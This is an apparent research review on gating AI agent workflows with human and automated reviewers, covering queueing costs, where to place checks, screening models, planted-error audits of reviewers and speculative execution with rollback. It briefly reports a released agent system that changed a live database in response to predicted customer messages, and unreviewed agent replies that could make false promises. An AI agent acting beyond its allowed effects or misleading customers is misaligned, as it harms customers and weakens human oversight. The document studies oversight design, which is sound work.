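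Automated review may not be enough to prevent delays. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). This correlation could hide a real benefit if the people with the most to review were the quickest to try AI.

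### How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

The Claude Code team is more positive about automated review. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang write that Claude produces about 90% of the tool's code. Claude tests each change, and a second agent reviews it in a fresh context before anyone opens a pull request. More agents then look for bugs and security problems, and unresolved findings block the merge.

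A classifier estimates the risk of each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It also tracks how long each pull request waits for a human, and treats a rise in reversals or incidents as a sign that it has cut human review too far.

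From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is some evidence that a team can reduce human review without an obvious rise in bad changes. But the figures come from Anthropic's account of its own product. The team also put a lot of work into ways to undo mistakes quickly, such as switching off a faulty feature without reversing the code, so the share of reversals may understate the number of mistakes. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the automated reviewers.

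A code merge is one kind of gate, but its delays don't directly predict delays between subtasks. While a pull request waits, its author can often work on something else or even build on the unapproved code, but in a strictly gated workflow, every task that needs the result has to wait. The reviews also differ in difficulty. Comparing ten extracted figures with a filing may take a few minutes, whereas reviewing a large code change can require knowledge of the whole program. The field data is therefore more useful for showing how reviewers respond to overload than for predicting how long a gated workflow will take.

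### Keeping reviewers below their limit

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, lists among its concerns that oversight could become saturated before people can intervene. Teams can relieve the pressure by reviewing fewer subtasks or letting dependent work start early, but they can also shorten the review queue while keeping every approval gate.

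Adding a reviewer can cut the wait by far more than half. In the example with five submissions an hour, a second reviewer on the same queue reduces the average wait from 50 minutes to about two. But both reviewers must be able to handle any submission. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new reviewer who can't judge most of the work will take on much less of it.

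Better first submissions also shorten the wait. If every subtask passed on its first attempt, the reviewer would receive four submissions an hour instead of five, and the wait would fall from 50 minutes to 20. The chain of six gates would then add 3 hours instead of 7.5. This is a good reason to have the worker run tests, or an automated reviewer look for routine mistakes, before a person sees the result. The developers in Murphy-Hill's study rated moving the burden of review to earlier stages among the most useful strategies.

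Hiring can't keep up for long if agents' output grows quickly. Naito calculates that when the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity is enough for only 2.6 years. Some recent growth has been much faster. Osmani and colleagues report that daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Giving each change a ten-minute human review would take about 52 people working eight-hour days in May and 625 in September.

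#### Limiting review hours and slowing the agents

Naito proposes capping the total time reviewers spend on review, for example at 100 hours a week across a team. An institution would set the cap by comparing past workloads with error rates and staying safely below the point where errors start to rise. When the hours run out, unfinished reviews wait until the next period.

The cap protects the quality of review but doesn't shorten the queue. If submissions need more than 100 hours of review a week on average, the backlog will keep growing, so the institution also has to control how much work comes in. That is hard for a patent office, where anyone may apply. Naito's proposal makes people wait for each submission above their allowance, but Naito has tested the design only in simulations with assumed growth rates.

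The supervisor in an agent workflow can limit the wait for approval because it decides when jobs start. It can run the agents more slowly, or start a new job only when an earlier one finishes. Suppose it allows six chains to run at once, each with at most one submission awaiting approval. A new submission then has at most five others ahead of it, so if reviews take ten minutes, the average wait can't exceed 50 minutes, however fast the agents work.

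Making some jobs wait to start, instead of waiting halfway through, doesn't increase the number of reviews a person can do. But a job that hasn't started has used no tokens, and a short queue gives the reviewer less reason to rush. These advantages follow from the arithmetic, and measuring how much they improve real reviews would take an experiment.

The limit should apply to human reviewers' total workload, not to each workflow separately. Ten supervisors that each allow six chains could still send 60 submissions to the same person.

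#### Planting errors to test reviewers

A team can test whether reviewers have started to check less by planting known errors among the submissions and counting how many the reviewers catch. Naito recommends these audits to detect a decline after the cap is in place. Approval times alone are hard to interpret, because a fast approval could mean an easy submission or a careless review.

A small test can detect a large drop in the share of errors a reviewer catches, but not a small one. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. A drop to 50% would probably show within a few rounds, while confirming a drop to 75% would take hundreds of planted errors.

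The tests also take up review time. In the example, the reviewer handles 200 submissions in a 40-hour week. Adding 20 planted errors would raise utilization from 83% to 92% and the average wait from 50 to 110 minutes. Adding 10 would raise the wait to 70 minutes. A team with busy reviewers should make room for the tests by starting fewer jobs that week.

Some of the planted errors should arrive when the queue is long, since a reviewer who does well when it is short may still rush when it is long. They should also resemble the mistakes that workers make. A cost figure that is ten times too high is easy to spot, so catching it is weak evidence that the reviewer would notice $71.2 billion in place of $63.1 billion. The scheduler needs a record of which submissions are tests so that it doesn't start dependent tasks if the reviewer approves one.

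## Which subtasks are worth gating?

A gate is worth having when its reviews save more than they cost. A review saves something only if the result is wrong, the reviewer notices, and the mistake would have cost more to fix later. For a single subtask, the condition is

*e* × *c* × *L* > cost of review + cost of delay

As before, *e* is the worker's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. *L* is the later loss that an early catch avoids. Both sides need the same unit, such as minutes of staff time.

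If a review takes ten minutes, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each early catch saves an hour of repair, a gate saves time overall only when more than about 21% of results are wrong. At a 10% error rate, the average review saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of repair, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. At 30%, it saves 14.4 minutes, so the gate is worthwhile. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the break-even rate rises to about 33%.

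Delay raises the break-even error rate. Say a submission waits 50 minutes for a busy reviewer, which brings the total delay to an hour with the review included. If the team values a minute of delay at a fifth of a minute of staff time, that hour adds the equivalent of 12 minutes of staff time, and the break-even error rate becomes 46%.

False rejections add another 4.9 minutes per submission, on average, if 30% of results are wrong, the reviewer rejects 35% of the correct ones, and each needless redo takes 20 minutes. Even without any delay, the gate then uses 14.9 minutes per submission and saves 14.4.

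*L* is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on what happens downstream. Suppose a later check would catch three quarters of the same errors, and each would then take 20 minutes to repair. Catching an error early would then save an average of 30 minutes of repair instead of 60, so at a 30% error rate the review would save 7.2 minutes per result, less than the ten minutes it takes. But if an error would reach a customer and take ten hours to repair, a ten-minute review saves time overall whenever more than about 2% of results are wrong.

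### The same problem in factories

Manufacturers have long had to decide where to put inspectors on a production line. In 1964, *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* showed that the cheapest plan is one of a fairly small set of extreme plans, so manufacturers don't need to consider every possible level of inspection at every point. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* found that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage.

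The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. If all results of a subtask are equally likely to be wrong, savings and costs both grow in proportion to the number of reviews, so reviewing half the results gives half the gain or loss of reviewing them all. Reviewing only some makes sense if the team can tell which are riskier or wants a sample to measure the error rate.

When inspectors make mistakes, a simple threshold still usually works, but *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* shows that it isn't always the best policy.

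The all-or-nothing approach also assumes a stable process. In 1985, Papadakis applied an inspection criterion by the quality-control statistician W. E. Deming to several manufacturing cases. The criterion assumes that someone monitors the process continuously and keeps out batches made while it was out of control. In an agent workflow, a new model version or a rewritten prompt can suddenly change the error rate, so the team should measure it again after each change. Deming hoped manufacturers would improve their processes enough to stop inspecting everything, but in several of Papadakis's cases they had not managed this even after a long time.

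A gate's value depends on which other gates are in place, so a team should compare whole plans instead of judging each gate alone. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, point out that each added workstation doubles the number of possible plans, which passes two million at 21 workstations. An agent workflow with six possible gates has 64 plans, which a computer can compare almost instantly, but good estimates of *e*, *c* and *L* are much harder to get.

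### Where a fault does the most damage

Ro and colleagues planted faults throughout agent workflows to find out which subtasks most affect the final answer. A planning model turned reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks into more than 100 different dependency graphs, and the experiments produced more than 15,000 execution traces.

For each test, they ran the workflow normally, introduced a fault at one subtask, reran everything downstream and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer changed. The average change over many faults is the subtask's vulnerability score. They used three kinds of fault, in proportions based on Cemri and colleagues' study of real failures:

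- In 52.7% of cases they replaced the subtask's output with a faulty one.
- In 28.6% they changed its instructions.
- In 18.7% they removed some or all of the context from earlier subtasks.

Final subtasks were the most vulnerable, because no later agent could repair the damage. First subtasks came next, since a misunderstanding there can affect everything that follows. Intermediate subtasks were the least vulnerable, though those that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than the rest. The number of tasks that depended on a subtask made almost no difference to its vulnerability.

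Their placement algorithm follows this order. Given a limit of *k* reviews, it selects the final subtask, then the first, then the intermediate ones with the most inputs. In the five-subtask financial report, it would choose the edit, then the figures, then the draft, which combines the ratios and the charts. The ratios and the charts have one input each and would tie for last.

With the same budget and verification methods, this order gave more accurate final answers than random or evenly spaced reviews. The complete system, Sherlock, improved accuracy by 18.3% on average over the same workflows without verification. Llama 3.1 8B did the subtasks, and verification might help a stronger model less.

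Placement accounts for only part of the 18.3%, because Sherlock also learns which verification method to use for each subtask. It scores each method by the accuracy gained minus a weight times the cost. Verification can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the method. On tool-calling tasks, Llama's accuracy was 65.8% without verification. When a judge model wrote a consensus answer from several attempts, accuracy fell to 39.7%, apparently because the judge often ignored the required format. When the same judge only picked one of the attempts, accuracy was 71.4%.

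The vulnerability scores estimate the damage from a fault that has already happened, so they are evidence about *L*, but not about how often a subtask goes wrong or how easily a reviewer would notice. They also leave out the time spent on rework. An error in the figures might affect the final answer equally whether it spoils one dependent task or ten, but ten take longer to redo. The number of dependents may therefore matter more to a team than it did in this experiment.

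Final subtasks score high almost by definition, since a faulty final output is a faulty answer. A final subtask also has no dependents, so reviewing it is an end check rather than a gate. The algorithm would place its first true gate on the first subtask.

Subtasks that merge several inputs are a concern because each added input is another chance to receive a wrong one. If each input has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a subtask with four inputs receives at least one wrong input 34% of the time. Shetwan and colleagues describe the same problem in assembly lines. However, some of the effect that Ro and colleagues measured could come from the subtask's position in the workflow, because branches often merge near the end.

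### The first handoff or the final output?

In their four-agent financial workflow, Singh and Pawar would check the first handoff, then the second. They call the check between the draft and the edit "economically unjustified" when resources are tight, and they argue that a check at the end comes too late. Ro and colleagues also consider the first subtask important, but they would give priority to reviewing the final output.

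Much of the conflict between these results comes from where each study planted errors. Singh and Pawar planted them only in the first agent's output, so their study couldn't test whether late checks help catch errors that start late. Ro and colleagues planted errors in every subtask, including the last, where only a check at the end can catch them.

The reviewers also had different information and powers. Singh and Pawar's program had reference values but couldn't judge an explanation, and their end check couldn't change the report. Ro and colleagues' verifiers had no reference answers, but they were given the question and could revise the result. A mathematics question often contains everything needed to check the final answer, whereas the edited financial report doesn't come with the filing needed to check it.

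Singh and Pawar's figures also understate how well the third check worked. It flagged only 10.7% of the planted errors, but just 24.6% were still in the draft by then, so it caught roughly 43% of the remaining errors. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Errors did become harder to catch in the draft, but the third check added little mainly because the workflow already had the other two.

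The third check was also fast, and all three together added about 0.9 seconds to a run. If an error takes an hour to repair later, a 0.3-second check that catches only 1.5% of errors saves time on average if more than about 0.6% of results are wrong. It can be sensible to skip a late check that a person would have to do, but there is little reason to skip a program this fast.

Early gates and an end check can both be worthwhile in the same workflow. The table applies the cost rule to the five-subtask report, using assumed numbers. The reviewers have the filing. A program checks the ratios, and people review everything else.

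| Subtask | Chance of error | Errors caught | Later cost avoided | Saving per review | Cost of review | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 10% | 95% | 60 min | 5.7 min | 5 min | yes, narrowly |
| Ratios | 5% | 99% | 40 min | 2.0 min | almost nothing | yes |
| Charts | 10% | 90% | 10 min | 0.9 min | 3 min | no |
| Draft | 30% | 50% | 15 min | 2.3 min | 15 min | no |
| Edited report | 20% | 60% | 240 min | 28.8 min | 15 min | yes |

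The final review saves the most time because a mistake in a published report would take four hours to correct. The draft is Ro and colleagues' third choice for review, but reviewing it would take more time than it saves because the final review comes only one step later. The decision to have a person review the figures could easily change. If the extraction agent got 5% of its results wrong instead of 10%, that review would take five minutes and save only 2.9.

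### Screening out the easy cases

A cheap screen can pass most results and send only the doubtful ones to a more expensive reviewer. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses Jev, a low-cost model that chooses between fixed options and doesn't write text, as the screen. Jev either passes a result or escalates it to an LLM, which accepts it or explains what to fix. A worker then makes any revisions.

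They tested the screen on 150 mathematics problems and 150 programming problems, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker. In one version of each test, they planted an error in the output of a randomly chosen agent. The table compares Jev with an LLM that judged every result and with a small general-purpose model:

| First reviewer | Maths: wrong results flagged | Maths: correct results flagged | Programming: wrong results flagged | Programming: correct results flagged |
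|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.3% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 6.7% |
| LLM judge | 96.7% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.7% |

Jev caught nearly as many errors as the LLM judge, and final accuracy was about the same with either. With planted errors, the workflow used 15% fewer LLM tokens with Jev in mathematics and 22% fewer in programming. Without planted errors, it used 29% fewer in mathematics and 24% fewer in programming. These counts exclude Jev's own tokens, but in separate tests with GPT-5 as the worker, Jev's fees were about 2% of the LLM's fees.

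If a screen flags a share *r* of wrong results and a share *f* of correct ones, the share of all results that it escalates is

*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

With 10% of results wrong and Jev's rates for mathematics, screening escalates 9.5% + 3.6% = 13.1% of submissions. If a person spends ten minutes on each escalated result and catches 80% of the errors among them, review takes an average of 1.3 minutes per submission and saves an average of 4.6 minutes. Screening could therefore make the gate from the start of this section worthwhile, which it wasn't without screening.

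The drawback is that the person never sees the wrong results that the screen passes. If 100 submissions contained ten errors, a person who reviewed them all would miss two. With Jev screening first, 2.4 errors would get through on average, and with a screen as weak as Qwen3-1.7B was in programming, 6.4 would. Even the weak screen satisfies the cost rule, since it leads to half a minute of review and saves about two minutes per submission. But a team that can't tolerate 6.4 errors per hundred submissions would need a better screen or a full review.

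Jev's rates may not carry over to other work, because the errors were planted and a model can often check a mathematical step or a short program by reading it. A screen without access to the filing would probably pass Boeing's $71.2 billion to the ratio agent. A team can estimate how many errors its screen misses by having the reviewer check a random sample of the results that passed.

### Reviewing by risk and reusing decisions

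Skipping review of results whose errors would be easy to undo also saves reviewer time. If a mistake takes less than ten minutes to fix, a ten-minute review takes more time than it saves, even if every result is wrong. But an error that is easy to undo can still do a lot of damage before anyone notices it, so *L* has to include that damage.

Teams can also write rules that let low-risk work skip human review. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a code change that touches only documentation, which can skip review if all the changed files are on an approved list and the automated checks pass. Changes to login systems, encryption, software dependencies or deployment scripts never qualify.

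A third option is to reuse an earlier decision when the same case comes up again. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested rules and reuse on 271,035 records of past decisions: 33,056 agent-written pull requests, 236,532 machine-translated passages from Wikipedia's translation tool, and 1,447 records from a writing assistant. For each record, they checked whether the system would have skipped the review and, if so, whether its decision would have matched the person's.

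| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews skipped with reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently | about 4% | about 32% | about 38% |
| Reviews skipped with reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

The system rarely reused decisions about code because the project, the policy, the test results and the change itself all had to match. For translations, only the source text, the two languages and the policy had to match, so the system could apply a decision about one draft to a different draft of the same passage. For writing suggestions, the match covered the preceding text, the prompt template and the policy, but not the suggestion. That omission probably explains some of the disagreement, along with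 differences in taste. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that reuse is safe only if the match covers everything relevant to the decision or a separate check covers what it leaves out.

The documentation rule worked well. It accounted for most of the skipped code reviews, and the system's decisions almost always matched the reviewers'. There was no rule for writing suggestions.

The translation rule did badly. It let short passages from low-risk sources skip review if they passed terminology and structure checks. This skipped another 8.2% of all reviews, but in about 63% of those cases the human reviewer had made a different decision, usually to edit the draft.

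Bindschaedler and colleagues searched all 25,004 disagreements in the translation test, including those caused by reuse, for signs of what people had changed. They found 1,768 cases where people had smoothed awkward wording, 1,531 where they had moved phrases and 145 where they had changed specialist terms. The rule's checks detected none of these problems. The other 86% of disagreements remain unexplained.

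A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since some edits may have been unnecessary and some approvals wrong. The records also don't show whether the original reviewers had the authority to approve similar cases later, so the results for reuse are closer to an upper limit on the reviews a real system could skip. Still, this kind of test is a good way to try out a rule. A team that ran the translation rule on its own past decisions would see the high rate of disagreement before using the rule to publish anything.

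## Can dependent work start before approval?

A strict gate keeps the next workers waiting during every review, even if most reviews end in approval. A workflow can use that time by running ahead, which engineers call speculative execution. It starts dependent tasks on the submitted result and discards their work if the reviewer rejects it. In the five-subtask financial report, this would work as follows:

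1. The extraction agent submits its figures. The scheduler saves that version and sends it to the reviewer.
2. The ratio and chart agents start immediately on the same version. The scheduler marks their output as provisional and records which version of the figures they used.
3. If both finish before the review does, the draft agent can start on their provisional output.
4. If the reviewer accepts the figures, the ratios and charts stay. They still need to pass any reviews of their own.
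5. If the reviewer rejects the figures, the scheduler discards the ratios, the charts and any draft. This is a rollback, and the dependent tasks start again from the corrected figures.

A strict gate has a single condition, which decides when a subtask may start. Running ahead needs one condition for starting and another for keeping the result:

may start(*v*) ⇔ for every *u* that *v* needs, a worker has submitted *u*

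may keep(*v*) ⇔ *v* has passed its own review, if it needs one, and the workflow may keep every input version that *v* used

The gate now controls what the workflow keeps and publishes. The ratio agent can use the $71.2 billion figure, but nothing calculated from it can leave the workflow until a reviewer has accepted the figure.

Suppose reviewing the figures takes ten minutes, calculating the ratios takes four and drawing the charts takes six. Under a strict gate, the ratios and charts would both be ready 16 minutes after the extraction agent submits its figures. If work on them starts before approval, they are ready after six. A rejection wastes the agents' work but usually causes little delay, because under a strict gate they would not have started yet. The restarted agents should get a fresh context, since the old one still contains the rejected figure.

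### What a wrong start costs

Sherlock, the system Ro and colleagues built to decide which subtasks to verify, starts dependent tasks while a verifier model is still checking the result they need. If the verifier changes the result, Sherlock reruns those tasks with the corrected version. Sherlock doesn't check the correction itself, so if the verifier replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, the error can spread to the dependent tasks.

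The expected waste is

(1 − *m*) × cost of the work started early

Here *m* is the chance that the verifier leaves the result unchanged. Early work includes both running and verifying the early subtasks. If *m* is 0.8 and the workflow has started three units of early work, it wastes (1 − 0.8) × 3 = 0.6 units on average.

Agreement was commonly above 60% for instruction-following, programming and mathematics. On tool-calling tasks it fell to 10–13% with some verifiers, and 10% agreement would waste 2.7 of the same three units. High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign, because a verifier that approves everything causes no rollbacks but also stops no errors.

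Sherlock starts only as much early work as can finish before the verifier does. Users can also set a budget for expected waste. At 80% agreement, a budget of one unit allows five units of early work.

Ro and colleagues compared running ahead with waiting for each verifier. The table shows the average reduction in time:

| Benchmark | Until all subtasks had run | Until the final output was verified |
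|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (multi-step reasoning) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The last column matters more for a gated workflow, because the other column shows how soon an unverified answer is available. The gains were also uneven. On OMEGA, the time to a verified output fell by only 5.5% at the 99th percentile, which describes the slowest runs. The worker was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and some of the verifiers took many times longer than it did, which left a lot of waiting time to use. Quick program checks would leave much less waiting time.

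Early work can still be usable after a revision, since the verifier may only have reworded the answer. Sherlock compares the old and new versions with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Ro and colleagues tested how well ROUGE-L distinguishes equivalent answers from different ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.83 for instruction-following and 0.88 for tool-calling, but 0.56 for code and 0.35 for mathematics. Sherlock therefore uses ROUGE-L only for instruction-following and tool-calling, and always discards early work after a revision to code or mathematics.

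The financial report has the same problem as mathematics. Correcting $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion changes a few characters on a page of figures, so a test of shared words would probably keep ratios calculated from the wrong number. Comparing the values that the ratio agent used would be safer.

### Starting from a guess

In Sherlock, dependent tasks start from a finished but unreviewed result. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) distinguishes this from starting even earlier, from a guess at a result that doesn't exist yet. When the real result arrives, software checks whether the guess was close enough.

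Correctly guessing what an agent will submit doesn't replace approval, because the submission itself may be wrong. If the ratio agent starts from a guess of $71.2 billion for Boeing's costs and the extraction agent then submits the same figure, the guess matches the submission but the figure is still wrong. Guessing also works only when there are few likely outcomes. A system might often predict which of three departments should get a customer's message, but it is unlikely to predict a cost figure to three digits without reading it.

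*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up programming agents, which spend much of their time waiting for tests and other commands, by predicting commands and running them before the agent asks for them. A small model predicts the agent's next command, and a second model predicts what that command will return, so the small model can predict the following command too. Each predicted command runs in a sandbox, a private copy of the project whose changes are kept separate from the main version.

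The main agent still chooses every command. When it chooses one that has already run, the software checks four things before using the result:

- The command must be the one the agent chose.
- The files it read must not have changed since.
- Its recorded output must be complete and unaltered.
- Its changes must still fit the current project.

Results enter the main version in the agent's order, even if the commands finished in a different order. In one run, a syntax check read a program file early, but the agent edited the file before the result was due, so the software discarded the result and ran the check again.

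With Qwen3.8-27B as the main agent, TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast as running the commands one after another on 100 software repair tasks, and the agent solved 41.7% of them with or without it. TomasuLLM was 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks and 1.27 times as fast on 18 very long programming tasks. Some of the very long tasks hit a six-hour limit, so Yu and colleagues measured those by progress.

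The speedup required a lot of extra computing. The prediction models used 1,480 seconds of GPU time per task, nearly as much as the main agent's 1,640, and the sandboxes used 56% more processor time. Only about 42% of predictions led to a result the agent could use.

Yu and colleagues found no wrongly accepted results in a sample of 4,010 checks. The check also stopped all 20 errors they planted. These checks test only whether an early result matches what the command would have returned at its proper turn, not whether the command was a good idea or the program is correct. Their false acceptance rate is therefore not comparable with a reviewer's.

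The record of what each command read is the part useful for gated workflows. A scheduler with a similar record could roll back only the work that used a rejected result.

### Holding actions that nobody can undo

Rollback can discard a file in a sandbox, but it can't recall an email. Fareed would allow early work only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no outside effects, like reading a filing or drafting text.
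- Repeating it with the right input overwrites the first attempt, as when a program updates the same database entry twice.
- The system holds back its outside effects until the check passes. An email, for example, could wait in an outbox.

An action that meets none of these conditions has to wait, however likely approval is. Similarly, TomasuLLM never sends network messages, restarts services or makes final submissions early, and it waits when it can't trace everything a command reads.

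*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecAgent, a system that places the review just before an action that would change something. A weak model works through a task and looks things up without waiting for review, but it must stop before changing a record. A strong model then reads the recent steps, keeps those before the first mistake, and replaces the faulty step. If it finds no mistake, the change goes ahead.

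The weak model was Qwen3.5-4B and the strong one Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, roughly a hundred times larger. The table shows the share of tasks solved and SpecAgent's time relative to the strong model working alone:

| Benchmark | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | SpecAgent | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| Shop customer service | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 54% |
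| Business workflows | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 57% |
| Food delivery service | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 69% |

SpecAgent nearly matched the strong model where the weak model was fairly good. On the business workflows, where the weak model solved few tasks, SpecAgent closed less than half of the gap between the two models.

Unlike Sherlock, SpecAgent pauses during the review. It saves time because the strong model reviews several steps at once, and models read text much faster than they write it. When Wang and colleagues ran the weak model on a slower local machine and the strong models in the cloud, the saving disappeared.

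More review made SpecAgent perform worse. In the shop tests, reviewing every group of lookups more than tripled calls to the strong model, and the system took longer and solved fewer tasks than the strong model alone. Holding replies to customers for review had similar effects, so SpecAgent sends them unreviewed in the customer service tests. The agent could therefore make a false promise to a customer, and a rollback would not withdraw it.

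Wang and colleagues also tested an existing system, Speculative Actions, which uses the strong model throughout. Its released code predicted the customer's next message and ran the resulting commands in the live database. It solved 72.0% of airline tasks and 48.5% of shop tasks, fewer than the weak model solved alone. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, but a plausible one is that the code changed the database in response to messages the customer never sent. The system's original paper describes limiting early actions to ones that are reversible, repeatable or sandboxed, so the result is evidence against the released code, not that design.

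### Is an early start worth the money?

Fareed weighs the time that early work could save against what it would waste:

expected value = *P* × *V* − (1 − *P*) × *C*

*P* is the chance that the workflow can keep the early work, *V* is the value of the time saved, and *C* is the cost of the early work. The formula counts *C* only when the work is lost, because work that is kept would have cost *C* anyway.

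In Fareed's example, an early start saves five seconds, valued at one cent each, and the early work costs 1.65 cents (*C*). With a 73% chance of success, the expected value of starting early is about 3.2 cents. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0 cent, and the decision depends on how much the operator minds wasting money. The workflow waits under the most cautious setting, which requires an expected value of at least *C*, but starts under the balanced setting, which requires half of *C*, or about 0.8 cents.

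The same rule can apply to unreviewed results if *P* is the chance that the reviewer accepts them. Suppose a person takes an hour to review the extracted figures, and starting the dependent task before approval saves 15 minutes. If each second saved is worth one cent, the time saved is worth $9. If the early work costs 50 cents in tokens, its expected value is positive when the chance of acceptance is above about 5%. Token costs are rarely a good reason to wait for a slow reviewer.

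The formula assumes that the system can always get more computing capacity. If capacity is fixed, early work can delay other jobs, and Fareed leaves accounting for those delays to future work. Fareed tested the rule only on synthetic data. These tests confirm that the formulas behave as intended, but not that the rule saves money in practice.

### When the reviewer is a person

Running ahead uses the time workers would spend waiting, but it doesn't make a person review faster. Suppose a chain has six subtasks, each taking an agent ten minutes, and each review takes an hour including the wait. If every submission passes, the chain takes:

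- 7 hours with a strict gate
- 6 hours and 10 minutes if agents run ahead but each review starts only after the reviewer has accepted the previous result
- 2 hours if reviews of provisional results can overlap

The large saving comes from overlapping the reviews, but this requires enough reviewers and may waste their time. If each submission has an independent 80% chance of passing, the first five all pass only 33% of the time. In the other 67% of cases, at least one is rejected, which undermines later results that someone may already have reviewed. Reviewing provisional results makes more sense when the reviewer is a program or an inexpensive model than when people are already overloaded.

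Running ahead can also make the review queue grow, because it removes a strict gate's limit of one waiting submission per chain. Sherlock's rule of stopping when the verifier finishes works well if verification takes seconds, but if a human reviewer doesn't answer until the next morning, the agents could work all night. If they complete 100 subtasks that depend on a result with a 20% chance of rejection, the expected loss is 20 subtasks, but a rejection would lose all 100. A cap on the number of provisional subtasks would limit both the loss and the queue.

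Reviewers might also be more reluctant to reject a result if a lot of work already depends on it. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments measured it. A reviewer who knows that rejecting the figures will waste a night's work, and perhaps delay a deadline, has a reason to check them less carefully or to approve a doubtful one.

If the figures are badly wrong, the work built on them is wrong too, so the amount of that work is no reason to approve them. The effort of redoing it matters only when the fault is minor and the dependent work would still be usable. A team could test whether knowing about dependent work makes reviewers more likely to approve by planting similar errors in several submissions and mentioning the dependent work for only some of them. In the meantime, it could leave any mention of dependent work out of review requests.

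### How waiting can be faster

Starting dependent work before approval shortens a job if its workers would otherwise be idle. If they have other jobs, they can work on those while they wait. In the earlier example, only 2.4 of the three units of early work were kept. Workers who spent the same time on tasks with accepted inputs would lose no work to rejected inputs, so the team could finish more overall even if some jobs took longer.

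Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, favour waiting for approval. Their system, SeqCV, runs subtasks one at a time and gives each one all the previously accepted results. It also checks each short piece of text as soon as it is generated, and accepts it if several different models consistently support it. Otherwise, SeqCV discards the piece and divides the subtask into smaller ones.

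Yao and colleagues report higher effective throughput than parallel pipelines and up to 30% better accuracy than existing agent systems. They attribute the speed to not having to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. A wrong definition takes one correction if it is caught before five agents start working from it. If they start in parallel before it is caught, each may build something different on it, and someone then has to repair all five results and make them agree.

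Suppose each of the five agents works for 30 minutes and nobody notices the error until their results are combined. The error then delays the run by 30 minutes, whereas checking the definition first delays every run by three. Ignoring correction time, which both approaches need, waiting is faster on average if the definition is wrong more than about 10% of the time.

Checking work in shorter pieces further reduces how much is lost to a mistake. If an agent makes a mistake early in a 1,000-word result and the only check comes at the end, all 1,000 words may have to be discarded. A check every 50 words can catch the mistake before the agent builds on it. But this takes 20 checks instead of one, each involving several models, so it saves time only if the checks are quick or errors are common.

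The comparison with parallel pipelines doesn't show that waiting for approval is better than starting early and rolling back quickly. In the example with five agents, a three-minute background check would stop the agents after three minutes instead of 30. Starting early would then take no longer than waiting, provided the agents had nothing else to do and rollback was quick.

SeqCV's test also works better for some results than others. Several models may agree on a common misunderstanding or fail to support a correct figure that appears only in a company filing.
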